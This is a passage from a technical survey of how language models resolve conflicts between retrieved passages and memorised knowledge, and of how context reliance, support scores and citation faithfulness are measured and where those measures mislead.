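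These are the shares of questions on which each model adopted the false answer. The figures for Llama and DeepSeek with the sentence alone are averages over the paper's three popularity groups.

| Model | Correct closed-book | False sentence alone | After a reminder | After giving its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% |
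| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% |

Claude and GPT-5.5 almost always accepted a sentence shown on its own, but rejected it on about 15% of questions when they had first answered for themselves. A reminder quoting the answer had little effect on GPT-5.5, perhaps because the model treated the quote as another statement from the user.

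Jeripity Venkata attributes the change to the structure of the conversation. But only the two-turn prompt also warned the model that a new source disagreed with it, and this warning may explain some of the resistance. Separating the two effects would require a fourth version with the warning but no earlier answer.

In the last column, DeepSeek appears to keep its original answer most often, but only about 21% of its two-turn replies did so. Another 25.5% gave neither answer, compared with 0.7% to 5.9% for the other models. DeepSeek's memorization ratio would be 21.1 / (21.1 + 53.4) = 28%, much lower than the 47% obtained by counting every reply that didn't follow the sentence as a sign of memory.

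The table also mixes facts the models knew with facts they didn't, since Jeripity Venkata kept every question regardless of the closed-book answer. Claude got 48% of the questions wrong closed-book. Even if it adopted the false answer on all of those, it must have adopted it on at least (85.1 − 48.0) / 52.0 = 71% of the questions it had got right, and possibly on all of them. For DeepSeek, which got 60% wrong, the same calculation gives a range of 0% to 100%.

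### Famous subjects

In the two-turn test, most models adopted the false answer much less often when the question's subject was popular. Jeripity Venkata divided the questions into three groups of 150 by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. Claude adopted the false answer on 95.3% of questions about the least-viewed subjects and 71.7% of those about the most-viewed. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 94.6% and 71.0%. (The paper's discussion section wrongly gives 94.6% as the figure for famous subjects.) Llama's rate fell from 84.6% to 53.8% and DeepSeek's from 64.4% to 43.4%, while Gemini's hardly changed. In a regression, the odds of adopting the false answer fell by 31% to 40% for each 2.7-fold increase in page views.

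Popularity is probably partly a proxy for whether a model knows the answer. In the version with a reminder, Llama adopted the false answer on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the regression doesn't separate the influence of popularity from that of knowing the answer.

The effect of popularity also depends on how the false sentence is presented. When it stood alone, four of the five models adopted it at least 94% of the time in every group, so popularity could make almost no difference. The same problem may explain why the usual effect of frequency did not appear in some of the largest models in *Memory vs. Context?*. In 17 of the 31 models, answers from memory were clearly more common for countries whose names appear often in text. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no such pattern, but with the standard question they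 gave the remembered capital in only 0.0% and 2.1% of cases, respectively, so frequency had hardly anything to influence.

How often a fact changes may matter more than how famous its subject is. Augenstein reports that in her group's DynamicQA dataset, frequency of change predicted resistance to a passage more consistently than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar effect by counting edits to each subject's Wikidata entry, and found none after controlling for popularity. The two results are compatible, because PopQA asks mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film, and because the edit count covered the whole entry, most of which was unrelated to the question.

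### Implausible alternatives

A program that picks false answers at random will sometimes pick absurd ones. In Jeripity Venkata's test, the program picked Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from around 1800 BCE, as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. A model may reject this answer because it has learned who Rand Paul's father is, or only because it has learned that the king lived too early.

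Jeripity Venkata noticed the problem because Llama adopted even lone sentences less often when the subject was famous, 72.0% of the time compared with 94.7% for obscure subjects. Of the 60 lone-sentence cases in which Llama kept its own answer, most involved facts it had got right closed-book, and a minority had impossible alternatives like the Assyrian king. Removing all 60 questions roughly halved the strength of the popularity effect in the two-turn test, though it remained statistically significant. The removal also discarded many of the facts Llama had memorized best, so the drop doesn't measure how much implausibility had contributed.

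Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, avoided this problem with newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They took exam questions on psychology, economics and health from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. One language model chose the wrong option that people would most easily mistake for the truth, and another wrote a document supporting it without being told which option was correct. Of 150 questions, they kept the 86 that each of the five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time without the document.

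In a multiple-choice test, the models usually adopted the document's answer. They also did so on ConflictQA, Xie and colleagues' dataset, but less often. On FaithEval, which contains openly counterfactual claims, they mostly answered from memory. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 resisted the document's answer more than the other three models. Recent models are therefore still easy to mislead about facts they know, as long as the false answer is believable. Testing them only on absurd claims would have led to the opposite conclusion.

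Luo and colleagues also recorded whether each response pointed out the conflict. Only about a third did, and the share was lowest for psychology, where the documents misled the models most. Responses that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer, but Gemini and Qwen sometimes mentioned it and still chose the document's answer. A context-following rate counts such a response the same as one that adopts the false answer without comment, although a user would learn much more from the response that mentions the conflict.

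In a second test, the models had to use the documents in realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet. As the documents became more plausible, the share of responses that flagged the conflict fell from nearly all to about 25%. The five models rated the documents' plausibility themselves, so the drop may partly show that models flag conflicts in documents they rate as implausible. The ratings don't measure how convincing an expert would find the documents.

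### The wording of the question

Most tests ask each question in one form. *Memory vs. Context?* used five, each preceded by the same false statement, for example that London is the capital of Poland. One form was the question "What is the capital of Poland?" The other four were sentences for the model to complete: "The capital of Poland is", the same sentence beginning with "Of course", "Poland's capital is", and "I learned that the capital of Poland is".

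Qwen3-14B preferred the remembered capital in 0.0% of cases when asked the question, 71.0% when completing the plain sentence, and 95.0% when the sentence began with "Of course". Qwen3-32B preferred it in 2.1% of cases with the question and 95.2% with the "Of course" version. The gap between the highest and lowest results was 7 to 16 points for the GPT-2 models and 23 to 90 points for Pythia, where it grew with model size. In the Ministral family, it reached 82 points.

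These gaps probably overstate what users would see, because few people end a request with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", and the phrase suggests that a well-known fact will follow. The instruction-tuned models were also given plain text without their usual chat template, so that they could be compared with untuned ones. Still, figures of 0% for one wording and 95% for another can't both describe how much Qwen3-14B relies on its memory in general. A test needs several wordings that resemble real use, and the spread in their results is as informative as the average.

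A negated statement is another useful control. When the text said that the capital of Poland is *not* London, Pythia-12B chose London 42 points less often, but the smallest Pythia model's answers hardly changed. The small model scores high on reliance because its answers depend on the text, but it apparently repeats the name regardless of the sentence's meaning.

### Model size and missing knowledge

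Among the 31 models, larger ones gave the remembered answer more often when it conflicted with the text. The rank correlation between size and memory use was 0.53 across all six kinds of fact. This agrees with Longpre and colleagues' finding about T5. Both results leave open whether larger models give more weight to memory or have simply memorized more facts.

*Memory vs. Context?* also tests recall with no conflicting text. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters named the right author for 0% of the books, so they gave no remembered authors in the conflict test either. A reader who saw only the conflict test might have concluded that these models were good at following the text.

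The strength of the correlation also fits this explanation. It was between 0.77 and 0.81 for athletes' sports, book authors, company founders and company headquarters. For capitals and official languages, it was only 0.48 and 0.43, and models with at least 1.4 billion parameters could recall at least 85% of those facts. So size mattered less where most of the models knew the answers. It still mattered somewhat, but the averages don't show how strong the correlation would be if each model were tested only on questions it could answer from memory.

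### Authentic passages

The tests described so far all use altered or invented text. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* instead gives models true passages that contradict their mistakes. It uses unaltered passages from six datasets and keeps only questions that a model answered wrongly without the passage. It also removes answers that the passage supports, such as a second correct answer that the dataset doesn't list.

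The table shows what happened to the wrong answers when the models saw the passages. Mixtral's figures for NewsQA add up to slightly more than 100% in the paper.

| Dataset | Kept its answer: Llama2-7B | Kept its answer: Mixtral-8x7B | Changed to the right one: Llama2-7B | Changed to the right one: Mixtral-8x7B | Changed to another wrong one: Llama2-7B | Changed to another wrong one: Mixtral-8x7B |
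|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.4% | 1.7% | 79.6% | 76.9% | 19.0% | 21.4% |
| SQuAD | 0.4% | 0.1% | 90.3% | 88.9% | 9.3% | 10.9% |
| NewsQA | 0.8% | 0.5% | 72.0% | 72.7% | 27.1% | 28.7% |
| TriviaQA | 3.4% | 6.2% | 79.3% | 74.3% | 17.3% | 19.4% |
| SearchQA | 2.2% | 3.4% | 61.5% | 69.5% | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| HotpotQA | 1.3% | 1.2% | 79.6% | 82.3% | 19.0% | 16.5% |

The models almost never kept their wrong answers, and the paper concludes that ignoring retrieved documents is not a significant practical problem. Two features of the design favour that result. A wrong answer is often a weak guess, which a passage can displace more easily than a well-known fact. The researchers also chose the prompt that gave the highest accuracy with passages, and that prompt told the model to extract the answer from the text. Comparing these results with those of Longpre and colleagues therefore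 can't show how much of the difference comes from using real passages.

Other wrong answers are the larger failure, averaging about 21% for both models. A memorization ratio would leave them out. For Llama2-7B, the ratio would be 1.6 / (1.6 + 77.0), or 2%, although the model failed to give the passage's answer on 23% of the questions.

When a model kept its mistaken answer, that answer often appeared in the passage. Asked who headlined a Super Bowl halftime show, one model said Beyoncé from memory. After reading a passage that named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest, it still said Beyoncé. When Llama2-7B kept a mistaken answer, the passage contained that answer in 32% to 88% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 28% of passages overall. This resembles Xie and colleagues' finding that a bare mention of the remembered answer was enough for ChatGPT to keep it.

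To test the connection, the researchers added the remembered answer after the passage under the label "Unrelated text". On SQuAD, Llama2-7B then kept its mistake in 12.0% of cases instead of 0.4%, and its accuracy fell by 13 points. Adding any extra name might have had some of this effect, so a test with a different wrong name would strengthen the evidence. Masking the remembered answer where it occurred naturally had a smaller effect, lowering the share of kept mistakes by at most 1.8 points. Accuracy mostly fell slightly too, so the models gave other wrong answers instead of right ones. In many of these cases, the models may have misread the passage.

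### Retrieved evidence

Even a real passage from a question-answering dataset is unusually helpful, because it nearly always contains the answer. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) built a more typical sample, DRUID, in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They collected 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites, searched the web for evidence on each, and had people label 5,490 pairs of claim and evidence. About half of the automatically retrieved texts took no clear position on the claim or didn't contain enough information to settle it. The synthetic datasets they compared DRUID with contain no such cases.

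Memory conflicts were also less common in DRUID. For Llama 3.1 8B, they occurred in 58% of DRUID's supporting evidence, compared with 97% of the supporting evidence in CounterFact, a set of false statements built from templates, and 71% of the refuting evidence in ConflictQA. That is still too common to call rare, as Hagström and colleagues do for conflicts in retrieved text. The overall frequency was lower largely because many of the texts support neither side. The claims were also ones that fact-checkers had considered worth examining.

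To measure the influence of the evidence, Hagström and colleagues asked the model to label each claim "True", "False" or "None", with and without the evidence. If *p* is a label's probability without the evidence and *p′* its probability with it, the change relative to the largest possible change is

$$\Delta = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p' - p}{1 - p} & \text{if } p' \geq p \\[2ex] \dfrac{p' - p}{p} & \text{if } p' < p \end{cases}$$

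Their score, ACU (accumulated context usage), is the average of the three changes, with the sign reversed for labels that the evidence should make less likely. It runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the evidence refutes a claim, and the probabilities go from 50% to 20% for "True", from 30% to 70% for "False" and from 20% to 10% for "None". The changes are −0.60, 0.57 and −0.50, so ACU is (0.60 + 0.57 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.56. As with NCU, a tiny change can have a large effect on the score when a probability is close to its limit, but no single question can produce an extreme score.

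On both synthetic datasets, refuting evidence often produced negative scores, meaning the models moved away from the evidence. Hagström and colleagues rarely saw this with DRUID, where supporting evidence also had less influence than in the synthetic datasets. So the synthetic tests exaggerated both how strongly models move toward supporting evidence and how strongly they move away from refuting evidence.

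Findings about what makes a passage persuasive didn't transfer well from ConflictQA to DRUID either. In ConflictQA, supporting evidence had more influence when it shared more words with the claim. In DRUID, that correlation was weak, as were the correlations between influence and most other single features. Refuting evidence from fact-checking sites had more influence than other refuting evidence, perhaps because such sites address the claim directly. All these results come from two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, judging claims, and may not hold for newer models or open questions.

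### What a sound test needs to check

The tests in this section control for different things, and none controls for everything:

| Test | What the model already knew | The competing answer | Answers that match neither source | The text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Not tested without a passage | Random, usually of the same type | Reported | Real passages with a name replaced |
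| Xie and colleagues | Tested closed-book, then confirmed | Another answer of the same type, or the truth if memory was wrong | Not possible, apart from "uncertain" | Passages by a language model |
| Jeripity Venkata | Recorded, but 38–60% of the answers were wrong | Random, of the same type | Reported | One sentence |
| *Memory vs. Context?* | Average recall measured separately | For capitals, another country's capital | Not possible in the test of wordings | One sentence, or a short passage |
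| *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors…* | Selected for wrong answers | The truth | Reported | Real passages |
| Luo and colleagues | Right at least 80% of the time, for every model | The most believable wrong option | Reported | Documents by a language model |

A sound test would record each model's answers without the passage, preferably more than once, and report results separately for facts the model already knows. It would use believable alternative answers, several natural wordings and, when there are two passages, both orders. It would also report the share of answers that match neither the passage nor the model's memory.

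Luo and colleagues also had the same program write documents that support the right answers, a control that most of the other studies lack. The models occasionally reported a conflict with these documents too, possibly because the documents contained other mistakes. Without this control, a model's rejection of a document for its style or a side detail would look like reliance on memory.

Some of these requirements conflict. Luo and colleagues' knowledge check removed 56 of the 142 questions that had suitable alternatives, leaving a small set that five strong models can all answer correctly from memory. These questions are well suited to measuring whether a model abandons a correct answer. But people add retrieval mainly for questions a model can't answer correctly from memory, so a test with real passages and weak or mistaken memories is closer to actual use. Both kinds of test can be accurate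 and still give very different rates for the same model.

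## Support and citation scores

Most of the tests so far need short answers and a second run with a different passage. Someone who runs a retrieval system for a hospital or a law firm usually has long answers, no reference answers, and one run of each question. The usual measure is then a support score, the share of an answer that the supplied passages back. Evaluation software often calls it "faithfulness" or "groundedness". "Faithfulness" is confusing because other researchers use it for whether the answer actually came from the passage.

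### Splitting an answer into claims

A support score takes two steps. First, a language model splits the answer into claims, each of which states one fact and makes sense on its own. Then a judge model compares each claim with the passages and decides whether they back it. The score is

$$\text{support} = \frac{\text{claims that the passages back}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024), in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o four sentences about the Boeing 717: it is a jet airliner, it has two engines, it is a twinjet, and it has two columns of seats. When asked to describe the plane, GPT-4o repeated all four facts and added that it can carry up to 117 passengers. The passage backs four of the five claims, so the support score is 80%.

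The fifth claim must have come from memory or invention, because the passage doesn't mention capacity. The other four could have come from either the passage or memory, since a model that has memorized the capacity of a Boeing 717 has probably also memorized that it has two engines. Therefore, only unsupported claims give evidence of where an answer came from.

Tao and colleagues nevertheless use support to identify the source of an answer. They gave nine models up to 50 sentences on each of 200 Wikipedia topics, and labelled each sentence of the answers "contextual" if the supplied text backed it and "parametric" if not. With 30 or more sentences of context, about 67% of the answers were labelled contextual. But the researchers had chosen Wikipedia because the models had probably trained on it, and in a check of five topics, the models wrote similar content with no context. Some of the 67%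 may therefore have come from memory. The changes in answer length are better evidence that the models relied on the context. Answers were longest with no context, much shorter with a few sentences, and longer again as more sentences were added.

### Citation precision and recall

Many systems attach citations to their answers, so researchers also score whether each cited document backs the statement it is attached to. Two measures are common:

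$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations whose document backs the statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{statements with a correct citation}}{\text{all statements}}$$

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give an example in which citation precision can be high even though the only fact the user asked for has no citation. A user asks how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer cites two documents for the word "novel", three for the title, and none for "three months". If all five citations are correct, precision is 100%. Recall is 67% if the answer is counted as three statements, because two of them are supported by citations.

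### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding measures support in long answers. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), it has 1,719 prompts, 860 of them public. Each contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, such as to answer a question or write a summary, and an instruction to use only the document. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) says that Kaggle, a data science platform, keeps the private prompts and tests the models.

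*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, in which two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each decide whether a response is supported. The score is the average of their pass rates. A response fails if it contains one unsupported claim that needs support. This rule is much stricter than scoring the share of claims that are supported. If each claim in a ten-claim response had a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, about 60% of responses would pass.

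A model could pass easily by saying almost nothing, so the judges also fail responses that don't properly address the request. One example is a summary that calls wind energy renewable and clean but mentions its challenges only by saying it has "some challenges too".

The table gives some of the December 2025 results, along with scores on a companion benchmark of closed-book questions.

| Model | FACTS Grounding | Closed-book questions |
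|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Answering correctly from memory and staying within a document are different abilities. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the closed-book questions but 5 points lower on grounding. GPT-5 mini scored far lower than o3 on the closed-book questions, but its answers stayed within the document much more often.

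In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed GPT-5.2 as the leader in grounding, with 76.17%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early leader, scored 83.6% on the first version of the benchmark. That version used different judges, so the lower 2026 score doesn't mean that models have got worse.

The judges' mistakes matter at this level. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of 320 responses. The counts below are calculated from their published rates.

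| Judge | Failed, of the 252 that people passed | Passed, of the 68 that people failed | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 35 | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 69 | 22 | 72% |

A judge that passed every response would have agreed with people 79% of the time, more often than either of these judges, but it would have caught no errors. People had passed most of the responses that each of the two judges failed.

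If these error rates applied to every model, a model whose responses were all fully supported would score about 78%, barely above GPT-5.2's 76%. The best models may therefore be closer to the highest achievable score than they appear. But the same rates would give a score of about 42% to a model with an unsupported claim in every response, and o3 scored only 36%, so the rates can't fully explain the scores. Either the judges' error rates vary between models, or many of o3's responses failed because they didn't address the request.

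### Support is neither accuracy nor reliance

Cheng and colleagues call a response "accurate" if it passes, but the judges only compare it with the document and the request. They don't check whether the document is right. The First World War example shows how support, truth and source can vary separately:

| Passage names | Model answers | Source of the answer | Supported? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
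| Germany | Germany | Passage | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | Germany | Memory | Yes | Yes |
| Taiwan | Taiwan | Passage | Yes | No |
| Taiwan | Germany | Memory | No | Yes |

The third and fourth rows show that a supported answer can be false and an unsupported one true. The first two rows differ only in where the answer came from, so they have the same support and accuracy scores.

Support does indicate reliance when the passage contradicts the model's memory. Models A and C from the earlier example have equal support scores on gold passages, but on substituted passages A scores 0% and C scores 80%. For short answers like these, the support score on substituted passages is the share of answers that match the substitute.

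### A near-perfect score with no passage

Some tools that report "faithfulness" count contradictions instead of support. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) used one such tool, DeepEval, to compare five ways of choosing passages for 250 biomedical questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote each answer from ten passages, and also answered the questions without any passages.

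| Condition | Faithfulness | Relevance of the answer to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Five retrieval methods | 0.893–0.902 | 0.658–0.701 |
| No passages | 0.978 | 0.287 |

The system with no passages had the highest faithfulness score. Bal and Puhan explain that the tool checks for claims that contradict the passages, and that without passages there is nothing to contradict. However, they describe the metric as requiring every claim to have support in the passages. By that definition, this system would have scored zero on any answer that made a claim.

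The difference between the two definitions also affects ordinary answers. GPT-4o's description of the Boeing 717 has 80% support, but it would score 100% if only contradictions counted against it, because nothing in the four sentences rules out 117 passengers.

For the same reason, the scores of about 0.9 with retrieval are hard to interpret. Bal and Puhan take them as a sign that their instruction to use only the passages suppressed invented claims. But if the tool counted only contradictions, it would have accepted invented details that were absent from the passages. GPT-4o-mini also judged its own answers, which Bal and Puhan acknowledge as a weakness.

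They conclude that faithfulness should not be reported alone, and the problem here does show up in the low relevance score. An even simpler safeguard is to run any support tool once with no passages or with random ones, because a tool whose score stays high isn't measuring support.

### Citations chosen after the answer

A citation can point to a document that backs the statement even if the model never used that document. Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalization for cases where the model answers from memory and then looks for a document that agrees. They call a citation faithful only if the document backs the statement and also helped to cause it. Some systems write the answer first and search for sources afterwards, so their citations cannot be faithful in this sense, even if their citation precision is perfect.

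To look for post-rationalization in a system that sees the documents first, they tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to give cited answers. It answered questions from Natural Questions using five retrieved passages. The test had four steps:

1. Have the model write an answer with citations.
2. Take a cited statement from the answer, usually only two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to the end of a different document.
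3. Ask the question again with the altered document among the passages.
4. Check whether the model repeats the statement and now cites the altered document for it.

A stray "Emperor penguin" at the end of a text doesn't show that the emperor penguin is the largest penguin. A model that cites the text for that claim is probably matching words. The model repeated the original statement in 63% to 70% of cases. This is how often it then cited the altered document:

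| Document that received the statement | Cited |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% (116 of 936) |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

In the experiment, the model cited 57% of the altered documents. The paper's abstract describes this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but the experiment doesn't measure the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful, which could be much lower or higher. The model may also have cited the original source alongside the altered one, in which case it could have taken the answer from the original and cited the altered document without using it.

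The two higher figures also lack a baseline. These documents were already on the topic, and the model had already cited some of them, so it might have cited a few for the statement in a second run even without the change. Repeating the test with an unrelated phrase added to the same documents would show how much the planted statement mattered. The result for random documents is easier to interpret, since nothing else about them would lead the model to cite them, but it is also much smaller.

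Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model on one dataset, and that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer. Even when a citation clearly resulted from word matching, that doesn't show the answer came from memory, because the answer may have come from another passage. They propose a more direct test but did not run it. It would apply the substitution test to a citation by changing the relevant fact in the cited document and checking whether the statement or its citation changes.

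The experiment shows that Command R+ often cites documents that merely contain the right words. Its citations, like the source labels in *DisentQA*, are therefore weak evidence of where an answer came from.

### When overlap and support disagree

Scores that compare an answer with a reference text are calculated without the passages, so an answer from memory can score as well as one from the documents. Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, report a case where these scores and support scores ranked systems in nearly opposite orders. In the LongEval task, systems received ten scientific papers with each question, some of them irrelevant, and had to write an answer with citations.

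They entered two systems built on the open model Gemma-4-31B, which received only the most relevant excerpts. One also filtered out weak excerpts before answering and removed unsupported citations afterwards. They compared both systems with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which received the papers' full text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged support.

| System | Overlap with the reference answer (ROUGE-L) | Cited papers that were relevant | Claims backed by any of the ten papers | Claims backed by the cited papers |
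|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 13.2 | 76.6% | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma with filtering | 12.6 | 69.2% | 78.4% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.8 | 90.4% | 55.9% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.9 | 100% | 55.3% | 52.8% |

The organisers call the second score citation precision, but it differs from the measure defined above. It is based on comparing the cited papers with a list of relevant ones, without checking whether they support the claims. Claude therefore scored 100%, although the papers it cited supported only about half of its claims. About 14% of GPT-5.5's claims (the gap between the last two columns) had support somewhere in the ten papers but not in the ones it cited.

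Michaels and Johnson conclude from these scores, and from reading some of the outputs, that the two larger models wrote mostly from memory. That is plausible for many of the unsupported claims, but they never ran the models without the papers to check. The prompt asked for a synthesis, so some unsupported claims could be reasonable conclusions that no paper states, and the single judge may have missed support for others in the ten papers. Supported claims could also have come from memory, so these scores don't show how much the models relied on the papers.

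The overlap scores, which compare answers with a reference, also penalised the filtered system for tending to decline when the excerpts lacked an answer. But its answers were only slightly better supported by the cited papers than the plain Gemma system's, and the difference was not statistically significant in a test on the 47 questions.

### Why support is still worth measuring

A user who wants to check an answer needs a source that supports it, wherever the answer came from. If a doctor asks about a dose and finds the same dose in the cited guideline, it makes little difference whether the model read the guideline or remembered it. Wallat and colleagues accept that citations make claims easier to verify, but argue that where an answer came from matters more in law and medicine, where the documents are complex and a reader may not be able to check them properly.

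Support scores also work where substitution doesn't. One FACTS prompt contains a study of pregnancies in women over 40 and a request to summarise its findings on three kinds of complication. There is no single name to swap, and testing the model without the study would be pointless because it would have nothing to summarise. A support score can cover every sentence of the summary and needs no reference answer. Michaels and Johnson used one during development for that reason.

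A support score measures only whether the current passage supports an answer, so it can't show whether the model relied on that passage. Suppose a model gives a drug dose from memory, and the dose matches a hospital's guideline. The answer gets a perfect support score, but if the hospital revises the guideline, the model will go on giving the old dose.

Researchers can still get some evidence of reliance from long answers by having the model answer both with and without the document, then scoring both answers against it. Suppose the document supports 90% of the claims in the answer written with it and 70% of those in the answer written without it. Most of the supported claims in the first answer could then have come from memory. If the document supported only 10% of the claims in the answer written without it, it would be the likely source of most of the first answer. Krishna and colleagues'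 comparison of nouns and numbers was a rough version of this test, and it showed that their system hardly used its passages.

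## When a model should follow the passage

A context-following rate can be judged only once someone has decided whether the passage or the model's memory should take priority. A rate of 90% is good in a model that answers questions about contracts and bad in one that reads anonymous web pages. Developers can also choose the rate. In *Parameters vs. Context*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2026) adjust a model's next-token probabilities where a passage makes the model less certain. By changing one setting, they could move LLaMA3-8B's rate of answering from memory from its unadjusted 42.1% to anywhere between 9.9% and 71.9%.

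### Three standards

Under the passage standard, a model should always give the passage's answer. This makes the most sense for private documents, such as contracts, where the model's memory is useless. It also suits facts that have changed since training, because a model can be as confident about an outdated fact as about a current one. The standard also makes answers easy to audit, because every answer comes from a known text and a reader can trace a mistake to a particular page and correct the page.

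Under the truth standard, a model should follow the passage or its memory, whichever is more likely to be right. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue for this standard in *To Trust or Not to Trust?* and call it "situated faithfulness". The case for it is strongest when a model searches the open web, where pages may be outdated, careless or deliberately misleading. Someone who asks which country the United States fought in the First World War wants the correct answer, even if the page the model finds is wrong.

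Under the instruction standard, the user decides whether the model should follow the passage. *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people checking a medical claim. One wants answers only from peer-reviewed studies and the other wants the model's own knowledge, so the same response could be right for one and wrong for the other.

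Longpre and colleagues' altered passage, which names Taiwan as the enemy in the First World War, separates the three standards:

| Response | Passage standard | Truth standard | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Taiwan" | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| "Germany" | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| "I don't know" | No credit | No credit | No credit | No credit |
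| "The document names Taiwan, but it was Germany" | Depends on the scoring | Right | Breaks the instruction | Right |

The last response is probably the most useful to a reader. *Who's Who* (2024), which deals with passages that contradict one another, similarly recommends that models tell users about a conflict instead of silently choosing one answer. However, string matching would count such a response as a match for either answer.

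### A test of the passage standard

Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, built a widely used test of whether models keep to a passage. Its 4,900 questions form three tasks:

- Unanswerable (2,400 questions): a language model rewrote each passage to remove the answer. One question asks whether more Dallas commuters carpooled or took transit in 2009, but the passage has those figures only for 2015. The right reply is "unknown".
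- Inconsistent (1,500): the documents support different answers. In one, the tiger in *Life of Pi* is called Richard Parker, and in another, William Shakespeare. The right reply is "conflict".
- Counterfactual (1,000): a passage argues at length for a false answer to a school science question, for example that a tree branch floats because wood is magnetic. The right reply is the false answer.

All the prompts tell the model to use only the information in the context. The prompts for the unanswerable and inconsistent tasks also tell it when to reply "unknown" or "conflict".

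On the counterfactual task, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without a passage, but when given one, it gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time. The passages were clear enough, since people found the passage's answer in 95% of a sample. Ming and colleagues count the other 52.5% of GPT-4o's responses as failures. Most of these were probably successes under the truth standard, but they failed the instruction standard because the prompt restricted the model to the context. *HalluLens* (2025) points out that this task is hard partly because developers train models to be factually accurate, which discourages repeating a false passage.

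The other two tasks are less controversial. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a language model, uses only those two, on the grounds that they match legal practice. A lawyer's assistant should report when the case materials are incomplete or contradict each other, but it doesn't need to follow a passage claiming that wood is magnetic.

Models from 2024 and earlier often failed these tasks too. Across 18 chat models, accuracy was 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points lower on the unanswerable passages than on the originals. Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, fell the most, from 75.8% to 7.4%. On the inconsistent passages, the Phi-3 models averaged 5.8% accuracy and the GPT-4 models 89.4%.

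Telling models to look for conflicts made them less accurate on questions with ordinary passages. When Ming and colleagues added that instruction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%.

### When the passage doesn't contain the answer

Under the passage standard, a model should answer "unknown" when the passage lacks the answer, even if the answer is in the model's memory. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead describe an ideal model as one that answers correctly whenever the passage and the model's memory together make that possible, and otherwise abstains.

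They call a passage sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite and plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. The answer doesn't have to be true, so the passage that names Taiwan is also sufficient.

Since this definition needs no reference answer, a language model can apply it to new questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples, compared with 81% for checking whether the passage contained the reference answer.

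Musique, a dataset of questions that require several facts, supplies its own passages, but they were insufficient in 55.4% of the examples. Across the study's three datasets, the leading models still correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient passages. Joren and colleagues attribute much of this to memory. Some questions had only two possible answers, and in other cases the passage contained one fact and the model supplied the rest from memory.

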